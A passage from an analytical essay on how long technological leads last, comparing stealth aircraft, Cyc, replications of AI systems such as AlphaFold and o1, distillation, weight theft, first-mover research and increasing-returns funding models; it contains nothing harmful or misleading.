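Part of the solution came from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, who had worked out how to fill gaps in the existing theory of how objects scatter radar waves. He published the work openly in Russian, and an American air force programme that translated Soviet technical literature passed it on. Designers at Northrop, one of the two companies involved, recognised it as a major breakthrough.

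The American programme leaked as well, and by 1975 Soviet analysts had learned of it from magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The Pentagon tightened secrecy in 1976 and did not reveal its first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, until 1988, five years after deploying it. Press guesses about how large the later B-2 bomber would appear to radar ranged from five square metres to a millionth of one, too wide a range to help anyone work out its capabilities.

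The Soviet Union had the theory and an early warning but still did not produce a comparable aircraft. Westwick attributes this partly to the difficulty of manufacturing. Workers had to make panels of unusual shapes far more precisely than before, from radar-absorbing materials whose properties changed with temperature and humidity. Both companies kept their designers and production workers in close contact so they could solve such problems together. Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's advanced projects division, claimed that the Soviet Union could not have built his earlier SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because its factories couldn't cut, shape and weld titanium well enough.

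The companies also drew on twenty years of earlier work. American agencies had paid for research on radar scattering since the 1950s and built special test ranges to measure it. Northrop had set up its own group of radar physicists in the early 1960s. Stealthy shapes tend to be unstable in flight, so the aircraft needed computers that could correct their course faster than a pilot could. NASA and the air force had been developing such computers for more than a decade. A country without all this would have had to build most of it before it could make use of Ufimtsev's theory.

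Secrecy probably protected the lead less than this accumulated skill did, and it was expensive. Westwick reports that security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 and separated its designers from the shop-floor workers they needed to talk to. But secrecy saved time on the F-117 by keeping auditors and most of Congress away, and Lockheed built the aircraft in 31 months.

### Are modern weapons harder to imitate?

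*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that advanced weapons in general, not just stealth aircraft, have become so much more complex since the First World War that imitating one no longer saves much time or money. This challenges an old idea that late starters have an advantage because they can copy the leader's research without paying for it. The Gillis think this was roughly true before the war. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later.

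A simple calculation shows why complexity could have this effect. If a weapon has n parts that must all work, and the copier gets each one right with probability p, the chance that the whole thing works is

pⁿ.

If each part works 99.9% of the time, a machine that needs ten such parts works 99% of the time, and one that needs a thousand works 37% of the time. Engineers test and repair, so in practice the result is years of delay rather than a machine that never works. Software makes the problem worse. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis gave the example of 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, every million lines would contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter runs on several million lines.

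Spies can help only so much with this. The Gillis told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that much of the relevant know-how is tacit and spread over many people, so stealing it would mean recruiting whole teams. A country copying the technology also needs its own advanced industrial base. In the second part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis added that China was behind in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software. It had trouble even with the engine of the J-15, a fighter of an older and simpler generation.

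The political scientist Robert Farley largely agreed but criticised the choice of cases. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he pointed out that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. Germany may therefore have caught up quickly because there was less to discover, and the century between the two cases may have little to do with it. The Gillis replied in the first part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the *Dreadnought* had been the most complex weapon of its time. That is a fair reply about complexity, but it doesn't answer Farley's point about new research, and comparing two cases can't show which explanation is right.

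Farley also thought that some of China's delay may be due to export restrictions and intellectual property law, which limit its access to the tools and components it would need. Governments restrict exports of military technology because they don't trust its complexity to protect it.

### Was anybody chasing?

A more basic objection is that rivals may have chosen to spend their money elsewhere. A country that fears stealth bombers can build better radars and missiles instead of its own stealth bombers, and the Soviet Union had long put great effort into air defence. In 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot down an F-117 with a Soviet system designed around 1960. If rivals mostly wanted to stop American aircraft, the decades in which they built no equivalent only partly reflect how hard one was to build.

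Gilli and Gilli argue that a lack of political will cannot account for the Soviet Union's failure to keep up from the late 1970s, and it is hard to believe that Soviet leaders were indifferent to American military technology. Soviet strategists thought that stealth and precision weapons were changing warfare, and according to Westwick they reached this view before the Americans did. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia could not afford to compete for years afterwards, so for much of the 1990s the United States had no rival that both wanted to match it and had the money to do so.

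China is a better test. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117 but only about 20 years after China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. The J-20 is supersonic, and its closer American counterpart is the F-22, which took about 24 years from the air force's first requirement to service in 2005. By that comparison, China needed about 80% of the original time, which is close to the average that Mansfield and his colleagues found for ordinary industrial products. China took about twice as long as the nine years the Americans had needed to get from the first studies to a deployed F-117, but the F-117 was a slow attack aircraft.

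The fair comparison depends on how good the J-20 is, which outsiders can't easily judge. In 2019 the Gillis compared the J-20 with the F-117 and wrote that nobody had yet matched the F-22 or the B-2. China has since produced the plane in large numbers and flown newer designs, so the American lead has probably shrunk.

Frontier AI has no shortage of pursuers, so the atomic bomb and the space race are probably better guides to it than stealth.

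## What must be copied: hand-coded and trained AI systems

How soon rivals catch up with a frontier AI model depends partly on what they have to copy. People can write an AI system by hand, as a long list of facts and rules, or train one by running a fairly short program on many examples. Today's leading models are all trained, but in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating, it was much less clear which approach would win. Their views on how easily rivals could catch up depended partly on the answer.

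### Cyc and the cost of writing rules

The best-known hand-coded system is Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. He thought that computers learned slowly because they started out knowing so little, and that somebody would have to type in common sense before they could learn the rest by reading. The examples Lenat (1995) gave in *CYC* of what his team typed in include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

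Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) explains how the staff found such rules. They read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In a sentence about a horse entering a barn while "its head" is wet, every reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. If the sentence says "its roof" instead, the word refers to the barn. The staff would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, look for the most general version that was still usually true (animals have heads), and write it in formal logic.

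A separate program, the inference engine, combines the rules to answer questions. Suppose somebody asks whether a person watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. The engine assumes that the person isn't smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so the person is probably smiling, though not certainly, since each rule has exceptions.

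A well-chosen rule can save a lot of typing. Cyc's staff would have needed roughly 100 million rules to cover every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing separately, with one rule to record that a moose is not a mouse, for example. Instead, they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule, that two kinds have no members in common unless one is a subtype of the other.

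Even so, the work was slow. By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years writing roughly a million rules, or 10,000 per person per year. By 2023 it had spent 2,000 person-years and written tens of millions of rules. If the total was about 25 million, the average had risen only to 12,500 per person per year, despite software that helped the staff generalise rules and spot contradictions.

A rival who wanted to write a similar set of rules would have needed a similar amount of labour, and hiring more people would not have sped up the work much. When Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, tried larger teams, they generally got less done in total because the work became less coherent. But a rival who obtained the file could have copied all the rules in minutes. Cycorp gave away part of the file until 2017, when it withdrew the free version. The last free release, in 2012, contained about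 two million facts, most of them simple classifications. Cycorp never published the source code of its inference engine.

Hardly anybody has tried to match Cyc's long lead, and nobody seems to have written another set of common-sense rules on its scale in forty years. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's approach may not have spread because the system was closed. A more important reason is probably that Cyc never gave Cycorp an obvious advantage worth copying. Its known commercial products did jobs that more ordinary software could also do.

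Developers eventually achieved much of what Lenat wanted by training language models on text. Lenat was right that books seldom state that horses have heads, but a model trained on enough text learns this from how people write about horses. Lenat and Marcus still thought Cyc could help check language models, because Cyc can list every rule behind its answers.

### What goes into a trained system

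A trained system has four ingredients: a method, data, computing power and the resulting weights. DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because the Chinese company DeepSeek described it in unusual detail when releasing it in December 2024. The table compares its ingredients with Cyc's rules.

| What a rival needs | Size | How it can leak | Cost of rebuilding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc's rules | Tens of millions of statements | A release or a copied file | About 2,000 person-years |
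| Training method | A few hundred lines of code for a simple model, far more for a frontier one | Papers, staff, spies | Many experiments |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | Much of it is already public | Collecting and filtering it, and paying for what isn't public |
| Computing power | About 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run | It cannot leak | The full price each time |
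| Weights | 671 billion numbers, or roughly 700 gigabytes | A release or a copied file | All of the three ingredients above |

The method for training a model can be short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published a program of about 600 lines that trains a model equivalent to the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A frontier developer's code is much longer, partly because it has to keep thousands of chips working together. A rival would most like to know which of the many possible choices work on a large model, and a former employee might be able to explain that in a few sentences.

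Schneider and Mittelsteadt argued in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023) that a lead in AI methods is less secure than a lead in aircraft. Building a jet from drawings still requires a factory that can make the parts precisely, as the Soviet Union found with stealth aircraft, whereas someone who understands an algorithm can program it. They expected hiring, espionage and open publication to erode any lead in AI methods quickly.

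However, a developer that knows the method still needs to run experiments. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, AI developers use most of their computing power for experiments, not for training the final model. A follower that could copy the leader's choices exactly would save most of what it spends on experiments. But the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have a lot to find out for themselves.

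Only some training data is public. Anyone can collect web pages, and charities and companies publish large collections of them. A rival can't as easily get the leader's conversations with its customers, or problems that the leader has paid experts to write. How a developer filters and mixes its data is also a valuable secret.

A spy can steal every ingredient of a trained AI system except the computing power. DeepSeek's final training run used about 2,000 chips for roughly two months, and anyone who wants to repeat it has to buy or rent the same amount of computing power. The time needed for training also sets a minimum lag. Epoch AI points out that a follower who learned everything about a new model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing.

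The weights contain the result of all this work in a file that fits on one portable drive. They are harder to use selectively than Cyc's rules, because a person can read, correct or delete a rule but can't do that with most individual weights. A rival can still run the model or train it further without reading them.

### Accumulated content or a few deep insights

Hanson distinguished a system's content, meaning its many small, separable parts, from its architecture, meaning its most basic features, which are hardest to change separately. Cyc's rules are content, while its logical language and inference engine are closer to architecture. He thought intelligence came mostly from content, which many people build up over a long time, so a project working alone would have little chance of getting far ahead.

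He tested the opposite view with a simple calculation, which Hanson and Yudkowsky includes. Suppose there are twenty deep insights about architecture, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and makes it just capable enough to find the next one. Together they would improve it by a factor of

2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

Hanson thought that even this would be nowhere near enough for one project to go from obscurity to taking over the world. He saw AI research as mostly variations on a few old architectural ideas. AI Impacts later summarised his position in similar terms. He argued that most of the value of tools is in fairly specific ones, and that there is no reason to expect intelligence to be an exception.

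Yudkowsky expected progress in AI to depend mostly on a small number of insights. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised endless recipes because they didn't know about atoms. Their successors did, and found chemistry much easier. He thought Cyc was an attempt to get by without understanding intelligence, and proposed testing it by replacing every English name in the system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play exactly as well after this change, but he thought the test would show that Cyc contained a little simple mathematics and no knowledge of the real world.

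Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite conclusions about sharing. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge to put into a new AI program. A chess programmer could buy a database of games, but the program still had to learn from them itself. He expected cheaper computers to make this more common, because relearning something from the raw data would be easier than translating what another system had learned. He thought a few major algorithms might be worth selling, but most of a system's improvements would be useful only to that system. Hanson replied that academics neglected compatibility because they preferred writing papers to making systems that worked. He admired Cyc because other projects could build on it instead of starting again.

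#### How the two views look now

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. In 2008 Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed, but the developers of today's leading models didn't need to. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to think human-level intelligence could be created by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, which is roughly how developers now train language models.

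But the raw data is mostly human writing, which is accumulated content on a far larger scale than Cyc's. Yudkowsky also badly underestimated how much computing power AI would need. He guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. AI designs have converged, as Hanson predicted. Nearly all the leading language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017.

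The evidence from games is mixed. Later in 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without seeing any human games and beat earlier versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view, since centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be unnecessary. Hanson answered that he had always expected narrow tools to manage without much content. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do, started by imitating human players.

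The later assessment of the debate's side predictions judged Hanson right about sharing. It argued that developers routinely reuse parts of trained networks, and that a better transformer would help almost everyone in the field. Two readers disagreed. One observed that developers mostly train each new system from scratch. The other thought that two language models have no practical way to exchange what they have learned, except by training one on the other's outputs. Averaging two models' weights sometimes combines their abilities, but generally only if both started as copies of the same partly trained model.

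Yudkowsky was right that an AI system can't easily absorb the internal knowledge of another one with a different design. But a developer can read a rival's paper, download the weights of a rival's model or train on that model's answers, all without merging two systems. How long a lead lasts depends more on what rival developers can obtain than on what AI systems can exchange, so Hanson's prediction looks better on this subject, even though he had the wrong kind of AI in mind.

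### Trained systems that others rebuilt

Several developers have announced an impressive trained system without releasing it, and others have then tried to build their own. The dates are usually clear, and so is most of what the followers knew.

#### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

In December 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. After nine hours of training it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, winning 28 of 100 games and losing none. Stockfish judged positions using rules that people had written and tuned over many years. DeepMind used about 5,000 of Google's own chips to play the training games, and it never released the program.

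DeepMind had published the general method, though, and a fuller account of the closely related AlphaGo Zero. A Belgian programmer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, used that account to write an open Go program called Leela Zero. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, who had worked on Stockfish, announced a chess version, Leela Chess Zero. Volunteers ran the training games on their home computers. In May 2019, 17 months after DeepMind's announcement, Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of a leading computer chess championship.

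Stockfish had improved a good deal by then, so Leela had probably passed AlphaZero's original level some months earlier, but nobody outside DeepMind could arrange a match to check. The volunteers already had most of the information they needed at the start of 2018, and spent much of the time after that fixing errors and waiting for enough games.

#### AlphaFold and its open counterparts

Proteins are long chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shapes from the chains. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far better than any competitor at a contest in November 2020. For months afterwards, outsiders knew only that a single network predicted the finished structure from related protein sequences, and roughly what kinds of components it used. Epoch AI notes that they didn't know the specific architecture, how DeepMind had scored the network's errors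 during training, or its other training innovations.

A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which it published in July 2021. The attempt partly succeeded. Epoch AI read RoseTTAFold's score as about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, on a common measure of how well a predicted protein shape matches the real one. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing power for training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

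DeepMind published its full paper on the same day, with the finished program but not the code for training it. Even with the full paper, another group of researchers took most of a year, until June 2022, to release OpenFold, a version that anyone could retrain and that was about as accurate as the original.

When DeepMind presented AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it published a detailed description of the system but not its code. By November, researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, which they reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3, and several companies had produced their own versions.

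#### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and that o1 did better the longer it trained and the longer it reasoned. It didn't disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

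DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. It scored 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics competition, slightly better than o1, but was a few points worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions.

DeepSeek had already published the central part of its method in February 2024, before o1 came out. The model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each answer a score, r. If m is the average score in the group and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, then training makes each answer more or less likely according to

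A = (r − m) / s.

Suppose one of four answers is right and scores 1, and the others score 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. The model gradually produces more of the kind of reasoning that leads to right answers. DeepSeek trained V3 this way without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning, and the model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

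Several other developers also had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Epoch AI also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI must have had a working version for some time before announcing one, so its true lead was longer than four months, though outsiders don't know how much longer.

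#### What the followers had to go on

| Original | Follower | Lag after first announcement | What the follower had |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess) | Leela Chess Zero | 17 months at most | A published method, volunteers' computers |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | 7 months, less accurate | An outline |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | 19 months (11 after the full paper) | The full paper, the finished program and its weights |
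| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1 | 6 months | A detailed description |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | The general approach, a similar method and a strong model of its own |

In these cases, once the first announcement had shown what was possible, a follower's resources seem to have mattered more than the details it was missing. DeepSeek had little information about o1 but caught up the fastest. It had thousands of chips, a strong model to start from and a large staff already working on the same problem. The Leela volunteers had a good description but had to borrow their computers, and they took longer.

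Five cases can't establish this, particularly since three of them concern protein folding. They are also all successes. Anybody who tried to rebuild one of these systems and gave up is missing from the table, so the typical attempt was probably slower. (The average gap between leading AI developers, measured over many models, comes up later.)

### Learning from a rival's outputs

Distillation gives a follower a shortcut that had no real equivalent for Cyc or the atomic bomb. A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token y a probability p(y), and then picks one more or less at random according to those probabilities. A second model, the student, gives the same tokens probabilities q(y). In distillation as researchers originally defined it, training adjusts the student to reduce

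−Σ p(y) log q(y),

which is lowest when the student's probabilities are the same as the teacher's.

A customer usually sees only the text, not the probabilities behind it. The student can still learn by making the tokens the teacher chose more likely. Over enough examples this has the same effect on average, although each example carries less information. Epoch AI considers it an abuse of the term to call this distillation, but most people now use the word this way.

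One system can learn from another's outputs even when their designs are very different. Stockfish's developers had added a small neural network to their chess program, and in 2021 they began training it on positions that Leela had evaluated. Leela's network was much larger and had a different structure. Stockfish could still learn from it because a judgment that White is winning means the same thing in any chess program, though Yudkowsky might have expected the two to be unable to learn from each other.

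Distillation uses little data by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates at about four billion tokens, and trained several smaller models from other developers on them. Some of these models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which had already been trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the distillation data added only about 0.02%. The smaller models already had general knowledge from their earlier training, and distillation taught them a way of working.

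The results for four of the models show the limits of this. Sizes are in billions of weights in use at any one time.

| Model | Size | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
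| Smallest student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student model kept most of the teacher's ability at the easier mathematics, but on the four-choice science questions it scored not much above the 25% expected from guessing. A student that does well on one test may therefore be much weaker on others, and small models tend to be especially poor at recalling facts.

Competitors also can't distill a developer's strongest model if the developer keeps it for itself or for selected customers. Even with distillation, a follower that wants its model to reason well on many kinds of task probably has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued.

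#### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages it used may have included text from those models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates from Anthropic's figures that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, some 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

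In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models. Distillation is common and isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

None of this shows how much distillation has helped, but Epoch AI's rough estimates give some idea. It describes Chinese developers as having about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and guesses that distillation lets a follower reach a similar level of broad ability with several times less. Factors like these multiply, so the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. If distillation is worth a factor of three, it makes up for

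log 3 / log 10 ≈ 48%

of a tenfold disadvantage. If it is worth a factor of five, it makes up for about 70%. Distillation could therefore account for a large part of the catching up but probably not all of it, because even a factor of five leaves the follower to find another factor of two somewhere else.

R1 is some evidence that followers also make progress in ways other than distillation. It matched a model whose full reasoning nobody outside OpenAI could see, and DeepSeek published a method that explains how. But that was in early 2025, and followers may rely more on distillation now. A better test would come if American developers managed to stop others from distilling their models. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models have kept up, they should then fall noticeably further behind.

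#### Stolen weights

A thief who stole the leader's weights would avoid most of the limits of distillation. The thief would have the whole model at once, even if the leader had never put it on sale, and would need chips only to run it. Further training could remove any safeguards the developer had built in. The owner would still have the original file, so it might not notice the theft for a long time, and it could not undo it. The lead would disappear that day, at least until the leader's next model. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on what would happen if a state made stealing the company's weights its top priority: "They would succeed." AI developers have tightened their security since he said this in 2023, but the weights have also become far more valuable.

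### Hand-written software becomes easier to copy

Companies have long been able to sell ordinary software without revealing its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Makers of pens and forceps had no such protection. A program called a compiler turns the source code into machine instructions and discards the names and comments that explain what each part is for. Customers receive only the machine instructions, so a competitor who wants to understand or change the program has to work backwards from those.

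Enthusiasts have recreated the source code of old video games. They write code for one small piece of the game at a time, compile it, and compare the result with the original. The piece is finished when the two match byte for byte. A group of volunteers finished recreating *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* this way in 2021, after nearly two years of work.

AI agents can now do much of this work. The task suits them because a computer can check each result against the original, so an agent can make thousands of attempts without anyone having to look at the failures.

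AI partly reverses the old difference between hand-coded and trained systems. Cyc was protected because a rival would have needed decades of skilled labour to write the same thing. AI is making that kind of labour much cheaper, but it does not make the computing power for a large training run cheaper in the same way. A developer who leads because of clever hand-written software now has more reason to worry than one with an advantage in chips.

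However, the exact comparison requires a copy of the program. AI developers run most of their software on their own machines, where competitors can see only some of what it does. An AI agent trying to rebuild that software would have no original to check against, so it would have to test its version by using it to train a model, which is expensive.

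## Whether success brings more success: first movers, learning and funding

A leader can stay ahead even when rivals copy everything it does, if success brings it enough money, customers and experience to advance again before they catch up. Economists call this increasing returns, which means that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. In the 1970s and early 1980s, most business schools taught a simple version of this idea. The standard advice to anyone launching a product, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, was to be first, but many firms that were first did badly.

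### What became of the first firms

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery listed three ways being first might help a firm. It can get a technological lead from experience, patents or research. It can take scarce things, such as the best sites, before anyone else wants them. Its customers may stay because switching to another supplier would take time or money. In later work, summarised in their handbook chapter *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

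They also listed four disadvantages. Followers benefit from what the pioneer spends on research and on teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait until it is clear which design works and what people want. A new technology may give them another way into the market. A pioneer with factories and old products to protect may be slow to change.

For a long time the evidence seemed to show that the advantages of moving first outweighed the disadvantages. Much of it came from PIMS, a database in which managers described their own businesses. Pioneers in the database had an average market share of about 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. But Golder and Tellis (1993) pointed out in *Pioneer Advantage* that failed firms could not answer the survey. When the survey asked managers whether their business was "one of the pioneers", about 52% said it was, including several competitors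 in the same market.

Golder and Tellis instead went back to magazines and books, preferring those written when each market was new. In the 1960s, for example, the financial press described Howard Johnson's as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains, though most people today would guess that the pioneer was McDonald's. The table gives their results for 36 kinds of product. An early leader is the firm that had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

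| | First firm to sell the product | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Brand later disappeared from the market | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered the market 13 years after the pioneer on average. For products that appeared after the Second World War, the average gap was five years. In those newer markets, the median pioneer led for only five years.

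Missing failures explain about half of the difference between this 10% and the 30% or so in earlier studies. The pioneers that survived had an average share of 19%, and averaging in the 47% with no sales at all gives

0.53 × 19% ≈ 10%.

The rest of the difference probably arises because the surveys misidentified pioneers. The early leaders' 28% almost exactly matches the PIMS surveys' figure for pioneers, so many of the "pioneers" in the surveys may have been successful followers whose staff had forgotten, or never known, who came first. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. Trommer's Red Letter sold light beer 14 years before Miller Lite, which an earlier study had counted as the first.

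Lieberman and Montgomery object to how Golder and Tellis drew the boundaries between markets. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines because 3M and others were already selling them, while Lieberman and Montgomery consider it the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection, arguing that if the categories are narrow enough, the leader of any market is the pioneer of something, and nobody could ever show that pioneers do badly. The choice of products doesn't seem to explain the result either. Golder and Tellis deliberately included seven markets with a famous pioneer, and the pioneer led in only two of them. In an article for MarketingProfs, they reported the same pattern after extending the work to 66 markets.

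Golder and Tellis didn't measure profits, though, and a firm can make a lot of money before it loses the market. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (2003), by William Boulding and Markus Christen, found that the first firm was more profitable than its followers for about 12 to 14 years, then less profitable because its costs were higher. The figures come from the same PIMS surveys, so they probably overstate the early advantage. Even so, the advantage would have lasted long enough to pay for a great deal of research.

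Pioneers seem to do worst where technology is changing quickly. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of them failed in durable goods such as video recorders, compared with 28% in goods such as soap and soft drinks, and thought faster technical change was the reason. A Purdue University dissertation, *Order of market entry and survival risk*, found that pioneers of industrial products survived longer than early followers in markets for modest improvements, but not in markets for really new products. European firms that pioneered second-generation mobile phone networks also lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived, according to research that UCLA Anderson Review describes.

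After almost four decades, Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He thinks an industry giant should usually let somebody else go first and then follow quickly. A small start-up may have to pioneer something.

#### A head start that nobody earned

Where pioneers do succeed, being first may not be the reason. A firm with better engineers will tend both to enter a market early and to sell more. Separating the effect of being early from the effect of skill requires a case in which luck decided who was early, and *The making of high-tech clusters* (Zeng, 2024) may provide one.

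In the mid-1950s American electronics laboratories were working with two similar materials, silicon and germanium, and it was not obvious which was better. Then engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor, a company founded in 1957, discovered that a layer of silicon oxide would protect a complicated circuit from impurities, a method that did not work with germanium. Laboratories that happened to hold silicon patents in some field, such as radio equipment, now had a head start in using microchips there over those that had chosen germanium.

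By 1965, choosing germanium had reduced a laboratory's chip-related patents in the field by about 41%, which Zeng estimates is equivalent to a delay of about three years. The laboratories with the head start also produced more advanced inventions and more new products. At engineers' conferences, they said a good deal about how to make their chips, which may have attracted customers, but less about experimental details that could have helped direct competitors. Zeng's paper is a preliminary draft, but if its results hold up, a lead can sustain itself for years even when the leader gained it by luck.

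### How a small lead can grow

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how luck can decide which technology wins a market in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side is clearly ahead, everyone has a strong reason to use it. Which side wins may depend on something as trivial as a dog running into the road.

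His model has two new technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more valuable with every buyer who adopts it, because people learn how to use and improve it. Suppose that a buyer who prefers B values it at 30 and A at 20, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. (The figures are invented.) If n_A and n_B people have already adopted each, this buyer will nevertheless choose A when

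20 + 2n_A > 30 + 2n_B, or n_A − n_B > 5.

At first the difference between n_A and n_B varies randomly. Once A is more than five adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and the gap can only widen. B might have been better for everyone in the long run. A small subsidy could have saved B early on, but once A is fifty adopters ahead, a buyer who prefers B still gets 90 more from A, so the subsidy for that buyer would have to exceed 90.

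Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology. A company that owned B could have cut B's price or spent heavily on improving it, so a lead over a rich competitor is less secure than in his model. His argument still applies to anything that attracts more support as it succeeds, including a company that needs investors.

#### A rule for funding

Suppose that investors look at how much progress each rival has made and divide the next round of funding accordingly. If rival i has made progress p_i, its share of the funding is

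p_i^a / (p_1^a + p_2^a + …),

where a measures how strongly funding favours the leader. Suppose also that each rival's progress in the next round is proportional to the money it gets. Two rivals who start at 60:40 then go on as follows.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60:40 | 60:40 | 60:40 |
| After one round | 55:45 | 60:40 | 69:31 |
| After two rounds | 53:47 | 60:40 | 84:16 |

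If *a* is above one, the leader's share grows until the follower has almost nothing, and if *a* is below one, the follower catches up even without copying.

The split changes more slowly if past progress keeps its value. If the two rivals have 60 and 40 discoveries and the next 100 are split 69:31, the totals are 129 and 71, or about 65:35.

Mathematicians have studied a random version of this rule, in which balls fall one at a time into bins and a bin's chance of getting the next ball depends on how many it already has. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) explains that when a is above one, a single bin eventually gets every new ball. When a is below one, the bins' shares become equal, and when it is exactly one, the shares settle at levels that depend on early luck.

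"Eventually" can be a very long time. Oliveira proved that the chance of there still being no clear leader after n balls falls roughly in proportion to

n^(1 − a).

If a is 2, doubling the number of balls halves this chance. If a is 1.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as many balls. But a clear lead tends to last. Once there are many balls, a bin with 52% of them will almost certainly never drop to 51%.

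*Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* explains that when a is between 0.5 and 1, the shares become equal, yet one bin eventually takes a lead it never loses. That lead can become an ever smaller fraction of the total. A developer in that position would always have a few more discoveries than its rival, but those extra discoveries would matter less and less.

#### What makes a larger or smaller than one

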